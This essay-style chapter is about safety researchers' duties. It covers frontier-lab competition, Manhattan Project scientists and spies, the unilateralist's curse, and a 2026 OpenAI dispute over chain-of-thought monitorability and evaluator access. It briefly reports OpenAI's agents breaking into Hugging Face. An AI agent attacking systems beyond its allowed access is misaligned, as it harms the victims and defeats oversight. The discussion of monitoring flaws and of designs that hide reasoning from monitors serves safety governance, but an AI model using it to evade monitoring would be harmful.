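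Pachocki conceded that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Zarkesh called the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. In the table's terms, OpenAI accepted the −1 and hoped to move both sides to 2. He also noted that OpenAI might expect to benefit commercially from a limit based on perplexity. The measure has other weaknesses, since laboratories train and test on different data, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look much alike on OpenAI's graph, though almost three years separate them.

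On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Smaller experiments continue, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

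Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. They discussed AI development in terms of commercial competition, national interests and humanity's interests, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They wanted shared standards so that progress could continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). OpenAI said that its September pause had had a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

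The proposals differ mainly in who would set the limits. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI wants an agreement among laboratories and Anthropic wants a law. OpenAI's essay doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement.

In the table, withholding beats sharing by 1 whatever the other side does, so a reliable penalty of more than 1 makes sharing the better choice even for a company that cares only about itself. Without a penalty, the companies have to rely on repeated dealings, which work least well when someone expects the race to end soon. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a flood of advances in training as early as 2027. An American law would bind A and B but not C, which is why Amodei's plan also includes talks with China.

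### Knowing more about rivals

OpenAI's disclosure could also do harm. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, which slow it down. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and its precautions determine the chance that its AI causes a disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, as can enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a safe rival. Surprisingly, giving the teams more information can also increase the danger.

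The reason is easiest to see with two teams that each consider losing as bad as a disaster. If both know who is ahead, the team behind has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, so the leader can take only the precautions that won't use up its lead. If full precautions would set a team back by 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader has a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. If neither team knows how capable either of them is, both can be more careful, because a small cut in precautions will often make no difference to who wins. When each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, they avoid disaster half the time if they know neither team's capability, and on average only a third of the time if they know both.

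Real laboratories know a lot about their own AI systems, and the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to make an agreement possible, so the model is a better guide to what might happen if none follows. The figures might then show several laboratories that they are nearly tied, which in the model is when the leader has the least room for precautions. The model also supports Zarkesh's complaint about hostility between the companies, because teams that are less bothered by losing have less reason to skip precautions.

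The researcher in the shared flaw case can warn C about the monitoring method while revealing little about how capable A's models are, as long as she leaves out the details of the models on which she found the flaw.

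## Who may judge what the public or humanity needs

Humanity can't tell an engineer what it wants, and the public can do so only on matters it knows about. Someone who owes her duty to either therefore has to rely on her own judgment or another person's. Engineers and scientists know more than most people about the dangers of their work, but nobody elected them, and they disagree with one another. In the summer of 1945, scientists who had built the atomic bomb disagreed about whether to use it on Japan and whether that was for them to say.

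### The advice from Chicago

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the American government on atomic policy, concluded that the bomb should be used on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton told the staff of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, and seven of them, led by James Franck, quickly wrote a reply.

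In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by saying they could not speak with authority about national or international policy. But they thought they had a duty to urge the government to study a grave danger to their country and all others, because almost nobody else knew of it. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control nuclear weapons. Even if no agreement was possible, they thought the United States should hold back from using the bomb, because rivals would start building their own later if they had to guess whether it worked. This second argument appeals only to the national interest, so officials could accept it without caring about humanity.

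Knowledge of physics helped with some of the Franck Report's judgments more than others. The report predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The report also expressed doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan surrendered within a week of the second bombing, but historians dispute how much the bombs contributed, because Soviet forces attacked Japan's army in Manchuria on the day of that bombing.

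Four senior scientists gave the committee the opposite advice on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They then disclaimed any special competence in political, social and military problems, although their judgment was partly political and military. Franck's group had made a similar disclaimer and faced the same difficulty, since any useful advice about the bomb had to go beyond physics. The two disclaimers make more sense as statements about who should have the final say.

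Leo Szilard, who had signed Franck's report, then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter*, which he sent to other laboratories with an earlier draft, Szilard pointed out that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis, and that the project's scientists would have much less excuse for silence.

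Franck and Szilard wanted the government to hear them but left the decision to it. Even this request met resistance. *Groves Seeks Evidence* records that on 4 July General Groves, who ran the project, wrote to ask Churchill's scientific adviser what Szilard had discussed with him in 1943. Mitchell (2025) says in *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings* that Groves stopped the petition. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found official lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. He concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

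### Teller's answer

Szilard also asked Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, for support, but Teller (1945) refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. He called it an accident that he and his colleagues had made the weapon and denied that this gave them "the responsibility of having a voice in how it is to be used". He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, and that the scientists' job was to get the facts to them by lifting the secrecy, which he expected to happen once the military situation allowed.

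Teller was right that making something doesn't give a person authority over its use, just as a locksmith has no special right to decide who may enter a house. But the people couldn't decide whether to drop the bomb, because they didn't hear of it until it had destroyed a city. In practice, his principle left the decision to a few officials and the scientists who advised them. Teller also gave his own opinion, despite denying that he should have a say. He wrote that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince everybody that the next war would be fatal.

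Teller later partly changed his mind. In his memoirs, quoted in *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012), he accepts that the scientists bore a special responsibility but still thinks they knew too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He says they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told Truman. According to Wellerstein, nobody on the project had put any technical effort into a bloodless use of the bomb. The senior scientists' statement that they could propose no effective demonstration therefore deserved less weight than it seemed to. Experts can develop such options without claiming any authority over the final choice.

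### The July poll

At Compton's request, Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, polled its scientists in July 1945. About two thirds of those eligible took part. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Proposal | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a quick surrender at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
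| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and don't use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

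The same votes can support different conclusions. The first three proposals, which allowed full military use in the end, received 87% of the votes, but the three that began with some kind of demonstration received 83%. The most popular proposal was ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean either a harmless explosion or an attack on a naval base. A scientist who wanted to do what her profession thought best for humanity would have learned little from the votes except that most of her colleagues in Chicago preferred not to begin with an all-out attack.

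### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

By then, two physicists at Los Alamos had acted on their own judgment. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had come to Britain in 1933. He volunteered his services to the Soviet Union in 1942, according to The National Archives, and became a British citizen that year. In his confession, *Klaus Fuchs confesses* (1950), Fuchs said that at first he meant only to tell the Russians that work on an atomic bomb was under way. They wanted details, and he supplied them. He thought the worst thing he had done was to give them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design. Later he grew uneasy and became more selective about what he passed on, but he didn't stop until 1949.

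Fuchs said he had believed that Russia was building a new world and that he had wanted to be part of it. According to Time's *Return of the Traitor*, he didn't feel he was betraying Britain or his friends there, because he kept his communist and democratic loyalties in "two separate compartments".

Hall was a 19-year-old American when he contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. He explained himself in 1997 in statements to two reporters writing a book about him. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* quotes him as saying he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He had planned one brief meeting to reveal that the project existed. According to the book, he also handed over a description of implosion, the method used to detonate the plutonium bomb.

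Hall's Soviet contact reported a different reason at the time. In the version quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, Hall said that no country except the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. This makes him sound much more partisan, because somebody who only wants to prevent a monopoly doesn't have to trust either side. The contact had a motive to report that his new source was loyal, and fifty years later Hall had a motive to present himself as neutral. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), Hall called his younger self "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself" but said he was not ashamed of him. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he never faced charges, while Fuchs went to prison.

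Both men said they had meant to reveal only that the project existed, but they ended up giving away designs, and neither seems to have expected how hard it would be to stop.

### What the spying achieved

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the American Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, but said the Soviet Union might have broken the American monopoly without them. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists mentioned estimates that the spies together had advanced the programme by about two years. It noted that some of them may have hoped to prevent a Western attack, but that the West turned out to have little inclination to attack.

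The spies' defenders can reply that nobody knew this in 1944, and that fear of the Soviet bomb may have discouraged the United States from using nuclear weapons in the Korean War. But some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion of South Korea. We can't know what would have happened if the Soviet bomb had come later, so any judgment of the overall effect is a guess.

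The Fuchs case helped push the United States towards the hydrogen bomb, the opposite of what someone hoping for a safe balance would have wanted. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed, Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. A 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists leaves open whether the case affected that order but says it definitely influenced his second order. According to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews later found that what Fuchs had told the Russians about the hydrogen bomb was totally misleading, so Truman's reason for rushing was shaky. The UK Government's *Sentencing of atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, 1 March 1950* (2020) notes that the spy scandals also gave Senator Joseph McCarthy headlines for his campaign against communists.

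### Which theories condemn them

Fuchs and Hall are easiest to condemn on the view that scientists owe their duty to their nation. Britain had given Fuchs refuge and citizenship, and Hall was helping a foreign power against the wishes of his own country. The Soviet Union was an ally until 1945 and was doing most of the fighting against Germany, which helps their case a little, but both kept passing on information after the alliance had broken down.

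On the case for the employer, Fuchs and Hall were wrong to break their promise of secrecy, unless keeping it would have wronged somebody. The case for the profession gives them little support. Merton's scientists treat findings as common property, but Fuchs and Hall gave theirs to one government, which also kept them secret, and much of what they gave away was their colleagues' work. There was also an open way to pursue a similar aim. In September 1945, 64 members of the University of Chicago's faculty petitioned Truman to share the secret of the bomb with other nations, the Chicago Tribune reported.

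If professionals owe their duties only to humanity, Fuchs's and Hall's disloyalty was not wrong in itself, and the question is whether they had good reason to expect their actions to make people safer. Fuchs greatly trusted a dictatorship that had killed millions of its own citizens. Hall, at 19, was guessing how a depression might change American politics. On the weaker version of that view, their promises couldn't require them to help hide a grave danger. But they did far more than reveal a danger. They gave a weapon design to a government they couldn't control, which was reckless in Douglas's sense.

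Merely telling the Russians that the bomb existed is much easier to defend. In June 1945 Compton and colleagues recommended that the United States tell Russia, France and China about its progress before using the weapon. Hall's original plan was much the same, except that he had no authority to carry it out. The democratic argument is that people who live with a danger should control decisions about it through leaders they can remove. It counts against Hall and Fuchs even if they were right about the bomb, because they decided for everybody and hid what they had done, so nobody could have corrected a mistake.

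The democratic argument was weaker in 1945 than it sounds. Most of Congress knew nothing about the bomb, and the people of Hiroshima had no vote in American elections. An elected government speaks for its own citizens, and it isn't obvious why this entitles it to decide what happens to others. But these weaknesses don't show that a physicist at Los Alamos was entitled to decide instead, since nobody in any country had chosen him.

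### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who care only about the common good can do harm if each acts on her own judgment, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose five people can each release a secret that would be better kept, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that release would be good. The secret stays safe only if all five judge correctly, so the chance of release is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten people, it is about 65%. If *N* people each have an independent probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one will is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

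Whoever most overestimates the benefits of release decides for everyone, even if none of these people is selfish or biased towards release. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

A large project is more likely to have a leak caused by one person's bad judgment. If 1,000 people could each give away something important, and each independently had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly deciding to, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. *Oscar Seborer*, a paper on the history of Los Alamos, names Hall, Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass as wartime spies there, and historians identified Seborer as a fourth in 2019. The calculation fits them imperfectly because their judgments weren't independent. Their shared communist sympathies made all of them likelier to make the same mistake.

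The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block something good. If five people must all approve a warning, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, they will block a good warning about 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the shared flaw case, the researcher might need approval from her manager, A's lawyers, its security team, its board and her government. Requiring all these approvals prevents rash disclosures, but it could easily prevent a useful one too.

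A majority vote does much better in both cases, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake, which has a probability of less than 1%. Again, this assumes that they judge independently. If all five rely on the same misleading report, the vote may be no better than one person's opinion.

A person who can't put the decision to a vote can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. She can ask what she would think if she learned that everyone else with the same power had decided not to act, and then act only if doing so still seems worthwhile. In one version of the model, someone with three such colleagues should act only if her estimate of the benefit exceeds the typical size of her errors.

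Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record doesn't clearly favour this kind of restraint. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in arguing that acting alone has usually been beneficial. But people may remember the successes better. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia, expecting little harm, and their descendants devastated farmland, yet few people think of him as a typical maverick.

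A better objection is that contracts, secrecy laws and fear of losing a job already discourage people from speaking, perhaps too much, in which case extra caution would make things worse. The model also leaves out who receives the information. Ellsberg's leak gave American voters facts they needed to judge their government's war, much as Teller had wanted the public to have the facts about the bomb. Fuchs, by contrast, gave a weapon design to a government that didn't answer to voters.

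### Who could decide instead

Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws and institutions where this would lift the curse. An elected government is the natural choice for a danger that stays within its borders. If the danger crosses borders, deferring to governments may recreate the problem among them. In one of the paper's examples, any of twenty countries could cool the whole planet by releasing particles into the air. If doing so would be a mistake and each government had a 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 88%. Rival governments also disagree because each puts its own citizens first. The researcher's government might keep the flaw secret from C to gain an advantage, and C's users couldn't vote that government out.

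A vote among peers has sometimes worked. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Those scientists could discuss the question openly, but the researcher at A can't ask safety researchers at C to vote on disclosing the flaw without revealing that it exists. If she leaves them out, all the voters come from her side. People who object to a project also tend to leave it, as Rotblat had by the time of the Chicago poll, so a vote among those who remain may favour carrying on. The experts may also be a tiny minority of the people in danger.

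An independent body could represent more people, but rival states have to agree to set it up. The Franck Report proposed an international board with agents living at uranium mines. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over nuclear energy, with no national veto over penalties for violators. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave anything up, and the plan failed. Each side would have had to trust the authority, or the other side, before it could see whether that trust was justified. A body that only receives findings and gives advice requires less trust than one that controls weapons, but governments can still forbid their laboratories to talk to it.

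If none of these can decide for everyone, the researcher can at least imagine a vote, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest doing when a real one isn't possible. She could include users of B's and C's models along with the experts. Most of these voters would probably want somebody to repair the monitoring, whichever country they hoped would lead in AI. That makes her case easier than the one in 1945, when the scientists disagreed about the aim as well as the method. The imagined voters would be much more divided about publishing the details.

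She should also find out who else knows. If several colleagues at A have noticed the flaw and none has proposed a warning, the warning may carry a danger that they have seen and she has missed. Or each may have assumed that warning people was somebody else's job.

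## Sharing safety findings with rivals and outside evaluators

A safety researcher may want to tell outsiders about a fault in a safety method, as in the shared flaw case. She may also have an incident report, evidence that a model can do something dangerous, or details of a design that her employer hasn't released. Each of these can help outsiders in different ways and allow them to do different kinds of damage.

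### Four kinds of finding

Everyone who relies on a safety method benefits from learning about its faults. Attackers could exploit this information too, but they lose most of their advantage once laboratories fix the faults.

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026. A full account helps the victim and other laboratories that run similar agents, but attackers might copy a technique from it. The laboratory that had the incident usually has the most to lose from disclosure, since it may face lawsuits and lose customers, so its managers are most tempted to keep quiet when outsiders have the strongest claim to know.

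A laboratory might find in testing that its model has a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through the hard steps of making a pathogen. Governments could use this finding to prepare, and laboratories with similar models could add safeguards before release. But a transcript of the test might serve as instructions, and rivals would learn from even a bare announcement that the capability is within reach.

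Sharing details of an unreleased design mostly helps competitors, including careless ones who would copy it. But some of those details bear on safety, so outsiders have an interest in them too. For example, a new design may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors less to read. The researcher can often report that effect without explaining how the design works.

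On each of the four views, she may tell different people:

| | Employer | Nation | Profession | Humanity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault in a safety method | Anyone her managers approve | Domestic laboratories, and foreign ones if a failure there threatens her country | Researchers who use the method and share their own findings | Everyone who relies on the method, privately at first |
| Incident report | Anyone the law requires, and others with approval | Her government and domestic laboratories | The whole field, without customers' data | The victim and anyone exposed to a repeat |
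| Dangerous capability | Anyone her managers approve | Her government, which may keep it from rivals | Researchers who can check the test securely | Whoever can build defences, without the recipe |
| Unreleased design | Nobody without approval | Her government, if national security is at stake | Researchers elsewhere, but only about its effect on safety | The same, unless preventing serious harm requires more |

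### What laboratories already share

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. This writing, called the chain of thought, is part of what A's monitoring software reads in the shared flaw case. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper on preserving this "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conceded that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect monitorability, meaning how well people can tell from a model's written reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

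The authors could sign without revealing any company's secrets, which probably helps explain why people from four rivals did. The paper didn't bind their employers either. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has since described chain-of-thought monitorability as fragile and getting worse.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the exercise as an example of cross-testing, which can reveal blind spots peculiar to one laboratory. Each company risked embarrassment from the other's findings, though each could have published embarrassing findings in return. Customers could already use the models tested, so the exercise is only weak evidence that the companies would open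 unreleased models to each other.

Companies can also share safety findings through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members fund independent safety research through the Forum, which announced a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell whether a fault found at A would normally reach B this way. It would not reach C directly, because all six members are American.

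A laboratory can instead show its findings to an outside evaluator, though it usually controls what the evaluator may repeat. When the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it read the model's raw chain of thought. METR (2026) disclosed that, in return, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post.

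### Confidentiality and competition law

The researcher is bound by her contract, which A can waive, and by American trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A new training technique easily qualifies. Knowledge of a fault may qualify too, since B could waste months on a method that A knows to be unreliable. A can normally share such information with B under a confidentiality agreement without losing this protection. Contracts and trade secret law therefore restrict the researcher much more than they restrict A, although whistleblower laws make some exceptions for her.

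Competition law restricts what the laboratories may do together. In the United States, competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead warns that companies collaborating on safety might restrict output, fix prices, divide up the market or exchange commercially sensitive information. A warning from A to B about a faulty method needn't involve any of these. A joint promise to delay models or avoid a certain kind of design is legally riskier, because the companies would be agreeing not to offer something that customers might want.

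Until 2024 the two federal competition agencies had joint guidelines recognising that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers can benefit. That year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter laboratories from such coordination, even if their fears are unfounded. He proposes legislation modelled on existing schemes for sharing information and doing joint research, together with official guidance. Guidance would also make it harder for a manager who doesn't want to help a competitor to use antitrust law as an excuse.

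### The dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who was also an author of the monitorability paper. The Journal's report in the Hindustan Times is the fullest public account of what led to the dismissals.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack, a workplace messaging service, and also on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He says he argued inside OpenAI that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outsiders couldn't see the company's intellectual property. The three outside investigators eventually got six days on site,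 according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

Balesni was trying to get competing companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for such an agreement, and Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

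On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers, among others, to meet with them. The team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some researchers had turned on disappearing messages for their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. In its first public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

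On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the article, which they said had undermined their work on limits between companies. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies in real time, and that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, to preserve monitorability, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

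OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a note reprinted by The Indian Express (2026). They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The note doesn't identify the information or the breach. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out. They agreed that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

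Korbak and OpenAI agree that his contact with METR was an issue. He says OpenAI told him only orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He later told the Journal that the complaint was about "unsanctioned channels". An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice.

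On the cross-company work, Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In its note, OpenAI supports the aim of his work but doesn't respond to his claim that senior people had backed it.

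Wang wrote on X, in a post quoted by the Financial Express, that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had failed to remove the access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong.

### What remains unproven

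OpenAI hasn't published evidence that any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider. All three deny it and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The disappearing messages are consistent with either account. They protect secrets if a phone is stolen, but they also erase a record that could have cleared or incriminated the people who used them.

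No one has proved that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers because of their views. All three had publicly voiced alarm shortly beforehand, which is consistent with retaliation, but the dismissals also followed a leak investigation in which OpenAI questioned other people. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, so it is very unlikely that anyone was dismissed just for signing it. Leading the work on monitorability may still have been enough to get someone dismissed.

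Both sides may be telling most of the truth. OpenAI could have had clear policies on sensitive information but no clear rules for an investigation that needed some of it. The researchers mostly say they followed the company's norms, which they could have done while breaking its written rules. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, says most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. He also grants an employer may have legal and ethical reasons for saying little. OpenAI's past conduct justifies some suspicion but doesn't show what these three people did.

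On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI did not end the work completely, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but reports that all three former employees regard them as a retreat from Altman's promise.

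### The dismissals on each of the four views

A defender of the employer would start with OpenAI's right to decide who sees its designs and how its staff talk to outsiders. If the three ignored a rule they knew about, they broke a promise, even if they meant well and did no harm. But OpenAI gave Korbak the job of dealing with METR, and if senior people approved Balesni's work, he was acting for the company too. The employer's view also relies on trust inside the firm. If the remaining staff can't tell what the three did wrong, the cautious ones may tell evaluators less, and perhaps their managers too, when OpenAI needs them to speak up. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing.

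Someone who puts the nation first would care who the outsiders were. METR and Redwood are American, and neither side's public statements suggest that a foreign laboratory received anything. Americans benefit if independent experts examine a company whose agents have attacked another American company. But a foreign intelligence service might get designs from a personal phone, which is a good reason to keep conversations about them on secure systems the company has approved. A nationalist might also have doubts about Balesni's project, since a promise among American companies to avoid unreadable models wouldn't stop C from building them.

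The argument that researchers owe their duty to their profession is the most favourable to the three. Korbak was helping outsiders check his own company's account of an accident, which is close to what Merton meant by organised scepticism. However, safety researchers also need companies to give outsiders access, and all of them lose if an insider is careless with a design. If the three mishandled design secrets, they let down their colleagues elsewhere as well as OpenAI, but if they didn't, OpenAI punished them for doing what other safety researchers rely on insiders to do.

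Under the weak version of the duty to humanity, OpenAI would have had no right to ask the three to help hide a grave danger. Their letter doesn't accuse it of asking, and they say in their defense that they kept its confidences. By their own account, then, they never had to choose between their promise to OpenAI and other people's safety. Under the strong version, the answer depends on the consequences. A leaked design might have encouraged other laboratories to build unreadable models, which the three were trying to prevent. The dismissals could also do harm by taking three experienced researchers off OpenAI's safety work and frightening others.

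### Whether the rules were right

Even a full account of what the three did wouldn't settle whether OpenAI's rules were good. A ban on discussing company secrets over Signal is easy to defend, because a company needs to know where its secrets are and what its staff have told people. OpenAI could make the rule easy to follow by providing its own secure channel. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it banned staff from discussing monitorability proposals with other companies' researchers. Such a ban would be much harder to defend, since OpenAI itself says the problem needs an industry-wide commitment.

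If a rule was reasonable and clear, good intentions don't excuse breaking it, though they may be a reason for a lighter penalty. Dismissing someone who opened an email by accident and reported it immediately would be harsh even if the rule was perfect. If a rule was vague, OpenAI shares the blame for the breach. And if a rule stopped staff from telling METR something it needed to know about a serious danger, OpenAI should change the rule, whether or not anyone broke it.

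### What clear rules would contain

Rules for contact with evaluators should first specify what staff may share. Anthropic set a fairly clear rule, which employees can apply in conversation without calling a lawyer, on 15 October, when it announced that six METR researchers had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

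The exception for architecture leaves a serious gap. Whether a model reasons in writing depends partly on its architecture, so the METR team might not hear about a change that makes monitoring fail. Anthropic justifies the exception by saying that architectural details have a high risk of leaking. Anthropic could keep most of the protection against leaks by always telling evaluators how a design affects monitoring and letting one or two of them inspect the design on site.

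The rules should also cover publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what was removed. Readers then at least learn that something is missing and whether METR objected. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in its lowest tier need its approval to publish.

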